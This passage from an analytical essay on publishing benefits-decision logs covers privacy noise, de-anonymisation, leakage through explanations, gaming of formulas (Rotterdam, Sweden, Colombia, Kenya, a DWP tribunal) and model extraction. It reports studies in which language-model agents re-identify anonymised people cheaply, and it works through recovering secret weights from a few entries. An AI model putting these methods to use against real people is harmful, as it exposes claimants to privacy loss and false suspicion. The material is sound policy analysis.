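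Noise works well for big totals but badly for individual decisions. An error of 6 is large for Millbrook but trivial for 10,000 suspensions nationwide. If an entry gave only the outcome, the office would have to publish the wrong outcome 38% of the time to protect the claimant equally well. Adding noise to the reasons would be even worse, because changing a document's arrival date from 4 March to 28 February could make a correct suspension look wrong. *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions* (Deuber, Keuchen and Christin, 2023) raises the same problem for court rulings, where a malpractice case may depend on whether a doctor was a specialist.

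The protection also weakens with each publication. If the same person could appear in twelve monthly counts, the twelve values of ε would add up to 6, and the factor in the condition would rise from about 1.6 to about 400.

### Finding people from text

The written reasons are the hardest part of a log to protect. "The form was late because the claimant was in hospital after the February bus crash" doesn't name the claimant, but the local newspaper may have. People used to have to search for the name by hand, which in practice gave most claimants some protection. Language models with web search have made that search much easier.

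Lermen and colleagues tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, an online forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts and asked the agent to identify the person. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying every entry in a log of 10,000 would cost $10,000 to $40,000. The researchers warn that these users were probably easier to identify than most people, since they had not tried to stay anonymous.

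Agents can also match structured records. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. They gave each agent the rating histories of 1,000 users and two ratings by one of them, with dates shifted by up to 21 days and half the ratings off by a star. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53.3%, compared with 56% to 60% for the specialised method originally designed for the task. An acquaintance has similarly imprecise information if they roughly remember when a claimant moved or missed a deadline.

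The usual way to protect people's identities in published text is to mask names, places and organisations automatically. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested this in October on invented interviews built from public facts about 822 real people. Before masking, the best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. The researchers then masked a sample of 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person, and at least one model could still do so in 85.3% of them. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time.

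Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and reduced the models' average accuracy on the sample from 75.1% to 34.2%. But an office can hardly publish false details in a log that people use to check its decisions. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method that rewrites only selected passages, and reports that it kept 72% to 76% of the text's usefulness. Even with this method, the details that identify people are often the ones that make the text useful.

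The office also cannot rely on instructing models not to identify people, because some of the best models in Wen and Li's test are free to download and the office could not control their instructions. Mistaken identifications can also do harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but a model gave a different answer, it usually named a specific wrong person. With a benefits log, that person could be falsely suspected of fraud.

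These tests do not measure the risk for benefit claimants very well. Wen and Li's subjects had all introduced themselves on a public forum, whereas many claimants have little about them online. But a former partner, landlord or employer may know private facts that a web search would not find.

### Attempts on anonymised court rulings

Court rulings are closer to a benefits log, because they contain official reasons and often concern ordinary people. Deuber and colleagues asked 54 law students to try to recover masked details from 50 anonymised German rulings. An average attempt took 33 minutes, cost about 7 euros and recovered 1.1 details that the researchers could confirm. These included cities, companies and authorities, but the names of private people were harder to recover. Initials such as "J. D." gave particularly weak protection. Many of the clues came from news reports, personal web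 pages and other court rulings.

German and EU law treat information as anonymous only if identifying someone would take unreasonable effort. Deuber and colleagues argue that 33 minutes of a student's time is clearly reasonable. By that standard, a log would still contain personal data if someone could identify the people in it for a few dollars, and the office would still need a legal basis to publish it.

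Other attempts to identify people have been less successful. Evert reports an experiment in which six people spent up to 35 minutes on each of ten German rulings, chosen because they contained many details that could identify someone. They identified an insurance company and a city, but no private individual. Some of their matches were false, such as a press report of a similar accident whose date was exactly one month off.

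Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) found in *Anonymity at Risk* that language models identified only one person across 7,673 Swiss Federal Supreme Court rulings. But when they gave GPT-4 seven rulings that people had already de-anonymized, along with access to a collection that included the relevant news articles, it identified five of the seven people. Those models are several generations old, and current agents can search for the articles themselves.

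Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* reports a much higher figure for Switzerland, where University of Zurich researchers de-anonymized 84% of judgments in under an hour. But they identified drug companies and medicines by linking the judgments to official databases, which is easier than identifying a private person.

In a recent US case, two AI models identified a public figure, an unnamed federal judge, from official misconduct reports. According to Above the Law's *Judiciary Tried To Hide ‘Sex In Chambers’ Judge’s Name* (2026), both models reached the same name in about ten minutes, and a source later confirmed it to Bloomberg Law. The judges who wrote the reports had avoided mentioning even their colleague's gender. The clues that remained included the judge's practice of hiring clerks for staggered two-year terms and references to a "District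 Attorney", a title that Florida does not use.

The same ability can help officials before they publish. In Legal Futures' *AI helping judges avoid jigsaw identification and inconsistencies*, Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, said that AI tools had found details for judges to remove that were not obvious. An office could have an agent try to identify the people in its own log, but if the agent failed, someone who knew the claimant might still succeed.

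### How explanations leak information

Even if an office tries to reduce the risk by publishing explanations without the underlying facts, readers can sometimes work out those facts. Suppose the log hid how many times the claimant had changed address but published the Shapley value for address changes, +10. A reader who knew that the average claimant has one address change and that each change adds 10 points could calculate that this claimant had two.

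Counterfactual advice narrows down a claimant's score in the same way. If the payment would have continued with one fewer late document, the score must have been between 50 and 54. If a review one month earlier would not have helped, the score must have been at least 52. Such advice is harmless in a private letter to the claimant but less so in a public log.

Counterfactuals can also expose other people. Some programs use the nearest real case in the office's files instead of inventing one, which guarantees that the example is realistic. The claimant's letter might then describe someone with one address change and three late documents who kept the payment, and the claimant might recognise a neighbour. Explanations that use similar past cases have the same problem, although they seem to help people make better decisions. The list of other customers' scores that the Vienna court's expert wanted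 for CK also had this problem.

Another risk is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Models often fit their training cases more closely than new ones, so someone who knows a person's details can run the model on them and look for an unusually confident answer. Explanations provide more clues. For example, a sharp jump in the model's curve at exactly 31 months since the last review might come from a single past claimant.

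Revealing that someone was in a fraud model's training data can harm them, because the data may consist of people the agency has investigated. Removing one case from 100,000 would barely change the invented office's three weights, so those weights reveal almost nothing about anyone, but a model with hundreds of inputs can memorise much more. Developers can limit this by adding noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

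None of this justifies refusing the claimant an explanation of their own suspension, because they need it to challenge the decision. Publishing explanations for everyone, or letting outsiders run the model as often as they like, is more dangerous.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

Rotterdam accidentally exposed personal data while trying to protect it. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the model calculated a score between 0 and 1 from 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, the length of a person's last romantic relationship and caseworkers' opinions. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year.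 Some had their homes searched, and people could lose some or all of their benefits over small errors.

The city paused the model in 2021. According to a WIRED article republished by 1619 Education, outside auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of its data could bias its results.

Meanwhile, journalists at Lighthouse Reports were sending more than 100 public records requests to European governments about systems like this one. Rotterdam was the most open, releasing the source code, the list of inputs, its own performance tests and its handbook for data scientists. But the code could not calculate anyone's score without a separate file containing the trained model, which the city withheld for about a year. It agreed to hand over the file days after an appeal hearing in September 2022, according to Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023).

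The city still refused to release the training data because it contained personal information about people the city had investigated. Instead, it sent a web page of histograms, bar charts that show how many people fall into each range of a variable, such as the number of days they had lived at their address. A histogram needs only the height of each bar, but the journalists found the real records of individual people in the page's code. Rotterdam confirmed the mistake, told them that "this should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer.

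The records did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes, but this was weak protection because there were 315 inputs. Fifteen yes-or-no facts have 32,768 possible combinations, more than the number of welfare recipients in the city. The journalists stored the data securely, restricted access and decided to delete it after publication. Lighthouse Reports argues that using the data was in the public interest and that European data protection law has exemptions for journalism.

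The journalists first compared the model's scores for different groups in the real data, such as men and women. They then made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both with the model. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from the gender input, because nothing else had changed.

The journalists found that the model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents, people with money problems and people who struggled with addiction. Speaking poor Dutch also raised the score, which the journalists treated as a sign of ethnic discrimination because language is closely linked to ethnicity. In the city's own tests, the model was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.

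The essential item for the audit was the model file, which the city released deliberately. According to the Pulitzer Center account, the leaked data made the experiment more robust but was "not essential". The journalists ran all their tests on synthetic data made to resemble the real records. The leaked records let them check how the model scored actual people, but this intruded on the privacy of people who had not agreed to share their details with reporters.

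For privacy reasons, the city also would not release data on whether the people the model flagged had broken the rules. So the journalists could show that women got higher scores, but not whether the model was wrong about women more often. Amsterdam found the biases in its own model by making that comparison.

Auditors need this kind of data, but they can have it without it being published. Rotterdam at one point agreed to let the journalists run tests on an offline computer in its own building, but then backed out. People can also choose to share their own records. The journalists asked welfare recipients to request their scores and inputs under the GDPR, which exposed only volunteers' data.

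Few cities have been as open as Rotterdam, and its mistake may make others more cautious. Feathers notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public didn't get a full picture of how the model worked until six years after it was introduced.

### Are court judgments a good precedent?

Supporters of publishing logs can point out that societies already accept public records that harm people's privacy. Court judgments in the United States generally name the parties, even when the case concerns a divorce, an illness or a debt. Deuber and colleagues explain that publishing judgments lets people learn the law and keep a check on judges. A benefits office also has power over people's lives, so it might seem odd to keep its decisions more secret than a court's.

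The comparison is partly sound, but it supports publishing a tribunal's rulings more than publishing the office's entire log. A ruling sets out arguments that readers can assess and that may guide later cases, which a log entry for one suspension rarely does. Such an entry is useful mainly as part of a pattern, and totals can reveal many patterns without exposing anyone. An office may also make thousands of decisions for every one that reaches a tribunal.

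Not all courts accept the privacy cost of publishing. EU courts generally anonymise their rulings. Only 2.3% of German court decisions in the decade before Deuber and colleagues' study were on free official websites, and fear of making mistakes in anonymisation may be one reason. In Switzerland, Nyffenegger and colleagues report at least 18 requests for name changes over ten years from convicted people whom others had re-identified. Countries settled these practices when finding someone in old records took much more effort than it does now.

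The invented office could reasonably publish noisy totals for all its decisions, and anonymised tribunal rulings with their full reasons. Deuber and colleagues suggest that before a court releases a ruling, one staff member should try to re-identify the people another has anonymised. At 33 minutes each, these attempts would take 55 hours for 100 tribunal rulings but 5,500 hours for 10,000 log entries. The office would give the individual log entries to auditors, who would need a way to show the public that they had seen the real log.

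## Does publication help people game the system?

Agencies often refuse to publish their rules because people might use them to cheat. Releasing the benefits office's formula would show every claimant how to stay below 50 points, and so would a published log of inputs and scores, since a few entries are enough to work out the weights. The harm depends on which inputs claimants can change, how hard the change would be for them, and whether the office would notice.

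### When changing an input pays

The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used that number to choose its pupils, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a model with two players. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person may then change their inputs, at a cost, before the decision-maker applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains them 2. In general, a person changes their inputs if:

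cost of the cheapest change that works < gain from the better outcome

On the day the third document was due, the claimant with 53 points could still have kept the score at 48 by filing it. Suppose a trip to the office would have cost 10 euros in fares and lost time, and avoiding a suspension was worth 400 euros. A claimant who knew the rule would have made the trip, but one who didn't might have left it until the following week.

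The decision-maker in the model expects such changes and chooses the rule accordingly. Suppose every claimant could easily hide a recent move and so take 10 points off their score. The office could respond by lowering the threshold to 40. Someone with a true score of 53 would then show up as 43 and still lose the payment. But the lower threshold could also penalize honest people. Someone with a true score of 45 who didn't hide their move would lose the payment, unless they started hiding moves too.

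Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get very close to the best possible rule when the cost of a change is simple enough, such as the price of extra books. For costs in general, even getting close is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can always find even a locally best rule, meaning one that no small adjustment would improve. An office with many inputs would have to settle for a rule that holds up reasonably well.

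Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its results. But they accept that some rules may work well only if they stay secret.

### Gaming or improvement

In this model, the decision-maker succeeds by giving each person the outcome they deserved based on their original inputs. The claimant's trip to the office would count as a failure, because someone who should have had 53 points received 48. That seems odd, since the office presumably wants documents to arrive on time.

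Whether filing on time counts as gaming depends on why late documents predict overpayments. If the office overpays people because it hears about their pay rises too late, filing on time prevents the overpayment, which is a real improvement. But lateness may just be more common among people who also hide income. In that case, filing on time lowers the score without lowering the risk, which is gaming even though the claimant has done nothing dishonest. The office can't tell from old cases which explanation is right, but it could find out by sending deadline reminders to a random half of claimants and comparing overpayments in the two halves.

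The three inputs give claimants different opportunities:

| Input | Ways to game it | Ways to really change it |
|---|---|---|
| Late documents | Send an incomplete form by the deadline | Send the full document on time |
| Address changes | Move without telling the office | Stay put, even in unsuitable housing |
| Months since last review | None | Ask for an earlier review, if the office allows it |

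If a claimant stays in a damp flat to keep their score down, publishing the rule has harmed them without reducing overpayments. This isn't gaming or fraud, because the claimant really has changed what they do. Publishing the weight on months since the last review wouldn't help a cheat, because the office carries out the reviews itself and claimants can't fake the dates.

### How checks change the calculation

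In the basic model, the decision-maker can respond to gaming only by changing the rule. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add the option of checking what people report. Faking an input then has an expected price:

price of faking = cost of the fake + chance of detection × what the person loses if caught

In their example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential, inflate their income or misreport their assets. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant, and getting caught is worth −1.

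| Option | Cost | Price if the lender detects 5% of fakes | Price if the lender detects 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Misreport assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

An applicant who lies about assets when there are few checks will earn the credential instead when there are more. So whether people can game an input depends on how much the institution checks as well as on the input. In the model, people know how likely they are to get caught, so publishing the level of checking helps deter them.

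Suppose hiding a move would cost a benefit claimant 20 euros, avoiding a suspension is worth 400 euros, and discovery would cost 2,000 euros. Hiding the move pays only if the chance of discovery is below 380 ÷ 2,000, or 19%. If the claimant could instead get below 50 by making the 10-euro trip with a document, hiding the move wouldn't pay at all.

In this model, the best level of checking is just enough to deter gaming, because checks sometimes accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that an organisation that ignores the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while someone who cares about everyone's welfare will prefer frequent checks with mild ones. A benefits office that wanted to publish its formula would probably have to spend more on checks, and it would have to account for the harm of wrongly accusing claimants.

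### Colombia's poverty score

The best-known case of a benefits formula becoming known comes from Colombia. In 1994 the country began a Census of the Poor, called SISBEN, to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Municipal staff interviewed families at home, and a computer program turned their answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. An urban family qualified with a score of 47 or less.

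Local officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet some time after July 1997. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. They found that from 1998 far more people scored just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it, and that the gap grew until 2003. They found no such gap when they applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score.

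They also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. About 415,000 people had highly suspicious answers, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and all scored 31. By a rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget.

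This is strong evidence that releasing a formula can lead to large-scale manipulation, but the formula went to the officials who ran the interviews and processed the answers. Families could hide a television, and some reportedly moved assets or borrowed children, but no family could have produced 45,000 identical interviews. Camacho and Conover focus on local politicians, who could win votes by getting people into the programme. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. It seems to have been smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers to keep watch, although that evidence is weaker.

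The effect of the release is also hard to isolate. While officials were learning the formula, the public was finding out that an interview alone did not qualify anyone, which made a low score more valuable to voters. The release probably made cheating much easier, but it may not explain all of the increase.

When Colombia began a second census in 2003, it used a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder for officials to aim for the cutoff, but it also makes outside checks harder. Camacho and Conover had used the earlier formula to recalculate people's scores. They found that the recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so most of the cheating must have happened before the program calculated the scores. For a benefits office, restricting who can edit a claimant's file may matter more than hiding the weights from claimants.

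### An experiment with disclosed rules in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) compared a secret formula with a public one at the same time, which nobody could do in Colombia. For their experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, they built an app that recorded how participants used their phones, such as how many calls and texts they made. They paid participants according to what the app inferred about them. The design imitated lending apps, which were popular in Kenya and set credit limits using similar data.

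The experiment had three stages:

1. In some weeks participants used their phones normally, and the researchers learned which habits went with traits such as a high income.
2. In other weeks the app paid for one particular habit, such as sending texts, which showed how easily people could change it.
3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 US dollars, to people whose phone use suggested a certain trait, such as a high income.

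In the last stage, the researchers randomly chose whether each person saw the rule. Those who saw it got the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders. In an appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give an example formula that starts at 200 shillings, subtracts 1 for every ten texts sent and another 1 for every ten evening texts, and adds 5 for every ten calls made.

The researchers also randomly chose between two kinds of rule. A standard rule used the habits that best predicted the trait in normal weeks. A robust rule allowed for how people were likely to change their habits, so it relied less on those that were easy to fake. When predicting income, for example, the robust rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which were much harder to change.

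The table shows the typical gap, across all traits, between what the app paid and what it would have paid if it had known the person's true characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. When the robust rule was disclosed, its error was only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

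People who didn't see the rule also tried to game it, but their estimated changes went in the rewarded direction only 38.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% for people who saw the rule. Secrecy therefore worked in the short run, mostly because people guessed wrong. It might work less well over several months, as participants compare their payments.

These figures do not apply directly to a benefits office. The researchers openly invited people to game the app, and nobody risked a penalty for sending extra texts. Phone use was also a weak predictor of income, explaining only about 3% of the variation between people. On the other hand, 10 dollars for a week is a much smaller prize than a benefit payment, and organised criminals would try harder.

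Before publishing a rule, an agency can estimate how much less accurate publication would make it, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) pointed out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study. The agency would measure how easily people could change each input, or ask experts, and then calculate what would happen if people knew the weights. Such forecasts can greatly overestimate the danger. In the 2025 version, the model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64.

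Organisations that keep their rules secret often retrain them when people start gaming them. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with one input that was very easy to fake. The retrained rule swung between relying heavily on that input and almost ignoring it. Its average squared error never fell below 1,000, compared with about 7 for the robust rule. The researchers picked a case in which manipulation does a lot of damage, but the result shows that secrecy and frequent updates don't guarantee a stable system.

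People also differed in their ability to game the app. Those near the top of the range found it about twice as easy to change their habits as those near the bottom. A published benefits formula could similarly favour claimants who are good with forms or have an adviser over others with the same needs, though a secret formula that leaks to a few people is even less fair.

### Hurfurt v Information Commissioner

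British law lets a public body withhold information if releasing it would be likely to make crime harder to prevent or detect and the public interest favours secrecy. The First-tier Tribunal applied this exemption to the Department for Work and Pensions' fraud systems in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026).

In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt asked DWP for its data protection impact assessments on profiling, machine learning and AI in its fraud intelligence service. These assessments set out the risks a project poses to people whose data it uses. DWP had five that matched the request but refused to release any, arguing that they described its data and methods in enough detail to help criminals. It released redacted versions in February 2023, after the Information Commissioner, the regulator, began investigating. The Commissioner then accepted the redactions, and Hurfurt appealed.

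He represented himself at a two-day hearing in May 2024. He agreed that DWP should withhold some material, such as details of its cyber security, but thought it had blacked out too much. This was hard to argue because he couldn't see what was under the redactions. DWP released more during the hearing, including the risk scores in the assessments. By the end it had disclosed most of the assessment covering its model for spotting fraud in Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. The tribunal dismissed the rest of the appeal in March 2026, almost four years after the request.

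DWP gave the tribunal two press reports about convicted fraudsters. In one, a group of seven had made claims with stolen identities. In the other, a group of five had obtained £53.9 million with forged documents between October 2016 and May 2021. When a claim was rejected, this group tried again until DWP paid. The tribunal noted that neither report suggested that the criminals had used DWP's data or any knowledge of how it processed data.

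The tribunal held part of the hearing in private and published a summary. Christine Caine, a witness for DWP, said the department worried more about organised groups than about individuals. She said disclosure might deter some individuals, but gangs would adapt. When the panel asked for examples of criminals exploiting information from DWP, she described criminals exchanging information to use in fraud. She did not know whether any of it was unpublished information about DWP's systems, because another team dealt with that. Mr Boundy, DWP's former head of advanced analytics, knew of several suspected attempts to get such information for criminal purposes. He also had limited knowledge of specific cases in which gangs had used it. DWP's lawyers also referred to intelligence, and part of the tribunal's reasoning is in a closed decision, so the public can't judge the whole case.

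The tribunal did not give DWP's own opinion significant weight. It relied partly on common sense, comparing benefit fraudsters to a thief who avoids places with security cameras. It reasoned that if criminals learned that DWP was concentrating on one benefit, they would probably switch to another, and that they could also combine pieces of information that seemed harmless separately. The tribunal found that most of the redacted material would be likely to help criminals, and that some of it, such as how teams operate and how DWP shares data, definitely would.

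The tribunal then weighed the public interest. It found DWP's general privacy notice inadequate, which strengthened the case for disclosure. But benefit fraud is expensive, and stolen personal data can hurt claimants directly. The tribunal also noted that staff check the cases the software selects, that DWP does not process data by reference to protected characteristics, and that other bodies oversee DWP. Most of the redacted text had little to do with AI or bias, so releasing it would not have told the public much about either.

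The ruling is reasonable about future risk. The exemption doesn't require proof that a crime has already happened, and few crimes are likely to have relied on documents that DWP had kept secret. The comparison with security cameras is sound for information about current operations, but much weaker for a description of how a model might harm claimants.

The remarks on bias are less convincing. A model can treat groups differently without using their protected characteristics, and DWP has found an age gap in one of its Universal Credit models. The redacted pages may have contained nothing about this, but that wouldn't show that the risk is small.

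DWP also benefited from its own poor drafting. The tribunal thought that much of the material should not have been in the assessments, because they combined risks to claimants with risks to DWP's systems. By the time of the hearing, the two were so mixed together that separating them would have left meaningless fragments. An agency could put the risks to claimants in a separate document, publish it, and keep the security details private. It could also keep a list of what it has already released, which DWP does not do. Without one, it is hard to know what criminals could learn by combining a new document with those already public.

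### What the Swedish agency kept secret

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency uses a machine-learning model to choose which benefit applications its staff investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes three years of mostly unsuccessful requests for information about the model. The agency would not say how many people its models had flagged or whether it had trained them on random samples, because fraudsters might use the answers. To test the agency, the journalists eventually asked for figures it had already published in its annual reports. It refused to provide those too, saying they were confidential.

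The agency's supervisor, which had criticised one of the models in 2018, gave the journalists the data behind its criticism after the agency had refused to release it. According to Lighthouse Reports, the data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017 over a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. The model had chosen 5,082 of them and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases were essential because they showed how often different groups made mistakes when no model was involved.

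Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to flag them. Among people who had made no mistake, it was 2.4 times as likely to flag someone with a foreign background as someone with a Swedish one. It was also more than three times as likely to flag people without a degree as people with one.

When the model flagged someone with a foreign background, it was right about 1.2 times as often as when it flagged someone with a Swedish background. An agency that cares mainly about finding mistakes could defend the model on that basis for some groups, but not for women, for whom the flags were slightly less accurate than for men. The Swedish agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that being selected is not a disadvantage because a person makes the final decision, although payments can be delayed during an investigation.

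The agency was also secretive about how it estimated fraud. It said that deliberate cheating in this benefit cost 800 million kronor (69 million euros) a year. It based this figure on a random sample of applications, and counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud without checking whether the parents meant to cheat. Under this definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. With a cutoff of four days, just over 6% would have. The agency would not explain why it had chosen two days, again because the answer might help fraudsters.

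Publishing error rates by sex or birthplace probably wouldn't help people game the system, because a parent can't change either to avoid an investigation. There is a stronger case for keeping the number of investigations secret. The data include 6,129 investigations, about 0.6% of the 977,730 applications, and a parent who knew this might take more risks. The list of the model's inputs could also help people game it, depending on what the list contained. The journalists never got the list, so they couldn't say how easy the model would have been to game.

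Other countries have been more open. Lighthouse Reports had already obtained technical documentation and evaluations of welfare algorithms in France, Spain and the Netherlands, and Rotterdam had handed over a complete model. Some disclosure is therefore possible despite concern about gaming. These releases would also be a good test of the agencies' argument. If gaming is a serious problem, random checks by the French, Spanish and Dutch agencies should find more previously undetected errors after a release than before it.

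### When secrecy helps

Secrecy is most useful when people can easily fake an input, the agency rarely checks it, and the same people can apply many times. Organised fraudsters are far more likely to be able to apply repeatedly than ordinary claimants, who have one real claim and a lot to lose. Secrecy also protects information that quickly goes out of date, such as the benefit that investigators are targeting this month.

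But repeated attempts can also defeat secrecy. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for months, worked out its secret rule and took $30,000 in a day. The gang in the DWP case may not have needed to learn anything about the model, because repetition alone raises the chance of success. If a forged claim had a 20% chance of getting through, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Recognising forged documents when they are resubmitted would do more to stop this than hiding the model.

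The benefits office could consider each piece of information separately:

| Information | Use to a cheat | Use to outside overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Which records the office uses to check addresses this month | High | Low |
| Weights and threshold | High for address changes, some for late documents, none for review dates | High |
| Number of claims reviewed | Some, if the number is low | High |
| Share of suspensions that were wrong, by group | Almost none | High |
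| How the office estimates fraud | Almost none | High |

The weights are the only difficult item. They would be hard to keep secret, because a gang could calculate them from the explanations that the office owes suspended claimants. The office could instead reduce the weight on address changes, or compare addresses with other official records. It could also review a random sample of claims below 50 points, so that a low score never guarantees that a claim avoids review. The same sample would show whether people had begun to game the formula after publication.

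If the office still wanted to withhold something, an appeal body could ask which input the information would help people fake, how hard it would be to fake, and why checks would not catch the fake. DWP could probably answer these questions about the details of its current operations. The Swedish agency declined to explain how publishing error rates for women and migrants would help anyone evade an investigation.

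## What does a published log give to an attacker?

A claimant who hides a change of address to keep a payment is gaming the benefits office's formula. A security attack instead targets things such as the formula itself, the claimants' files, the office's computers or its staff, and it can affect thousands of cases at once. Someone who stole a caseworker's password, for example, could restart any payment. The two problems overlap, because a cheat would also want a copy of the formula. But they need different defences, since checking claimants' documents more carefully does not keep a thief out of a caseworker's account.

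### Copying the formula

Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its inputs and outputs. Suppose the office kept its weights secret but published these three entries:

| Entry | Address changes | Late documents | Months since last review | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 9 | 53 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 12 | 44 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 12 | 54 |

An attacker who guesses that the score is a weighted sum can call the unknown weights a, d and m, and solve for them:

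1. Entries B and C differ only by two late documents and 10 points, so 2d = 10 and d = 5.
2. Entry B then gives a + 10 + 12m = 44, so a = 34 − 12m.
3. Putting both results into entry A gives 2(34 − 12m) + 15 + 9m = 53, so m = 2.
4. It follows that a = 34 − 24 = 10.

Each of the three entries has to give the attacker new information. An entry with 4 address changes, 6 late documents, 18 months and a score of 106 would add nothing to entry A, because every figure is exactly double. If the office also added a fixed number of points to everyone's score, the attacker would need a fourth entry. The outcomes reveal the threshold, because someone with 49 points kept their payment and someone with 50 lost it.

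The same algebra works on some learned models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) applied it to logistic regression, a common model that converts a weighted sum into a probability. An attacker who sees the probability can reverse the conversion and recover the sum, so they need about 301 cases to copy a model with 300 inputs. The cases can be random, so a published log of inputs and precise probabilities would work as well as access to the model.

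Decision trees are harder to copy, because the attacker has to find every branch, and some branches may apply to nobody in the log. Tramèr and colleagues found them by choosing each new test case based on the previous answers. They trained their own models on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, then copied them as an outsider would. One logistic regression model took 1,485 queries, and a tree trained on German credit data took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. Both copies matched the original on every input tested. A reader of a fixed log cannot choose the cases, so for complex models an online tool that accepts unlimited queries is riskier than a log.

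Leaving out the scores slows the attacker down. When the services returned only the decision, some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. In the invented office, an outcome without a score shows only whether the weighted sum reached the threshold, but ten thousand outcomes would still narrow down the weights considerably.

### How much explanations help the attacker

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) examines explanations that give the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes. The gradient of the office's formula is always 10, 5 and 2, so a single explanation reveals all the weights.

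A neural network's gradient varies from case to case, but it still helps an attacker copy the network with fewer queries. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers built a copy with 95% accuracy from 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor of only about ten. Blurring the explanations by averaging the gradient over similar inputs made practically no difference.

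Milli and colleagues also proved that for a simple kind of network, the number of queries an attacker needs depends on the number of internal units, not the number of inputs. Such a network acts as a different weighted sum in each region of possible cases. The attacker queries cases along a line until the gradient suddenly changes, and the change reveals one unit's weights, apart from their sign. A second step recovers the signs.

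Counterfactual explanations can be just as revealing. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), one counterfactual is enough to recover a weighted-sum model if it is the nearest case by straight-line distance. The shortest route to the threshold changes each input in proportion to its weight. For the claimant on 53 points, the nearest case has about 1.77 address changes, 2.88 late documents and 8.95 months, and the differences from the claimant's own values are in the ratio of the weights, 10 : 5 : 2. Late documents are counted in whole numbers, though, and a letter with the counterfactual "one fewer late document" reveals much less. If distance is measured as the sum of the changes, the attacker needs one more counterfactual than there are inputs. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes a way to copy decision trees exactly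 from the best possible counterfactuals.

Newer measurements suggest that less precise explanations are less dangerous. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that copies a model, using SHAP or LIME to decide which inputs to vary next, on six datasets and five types of model. Compared with varying inputs at random, ranking them with SHAP lowered the copies' agreement with the original by an average of 0.16 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

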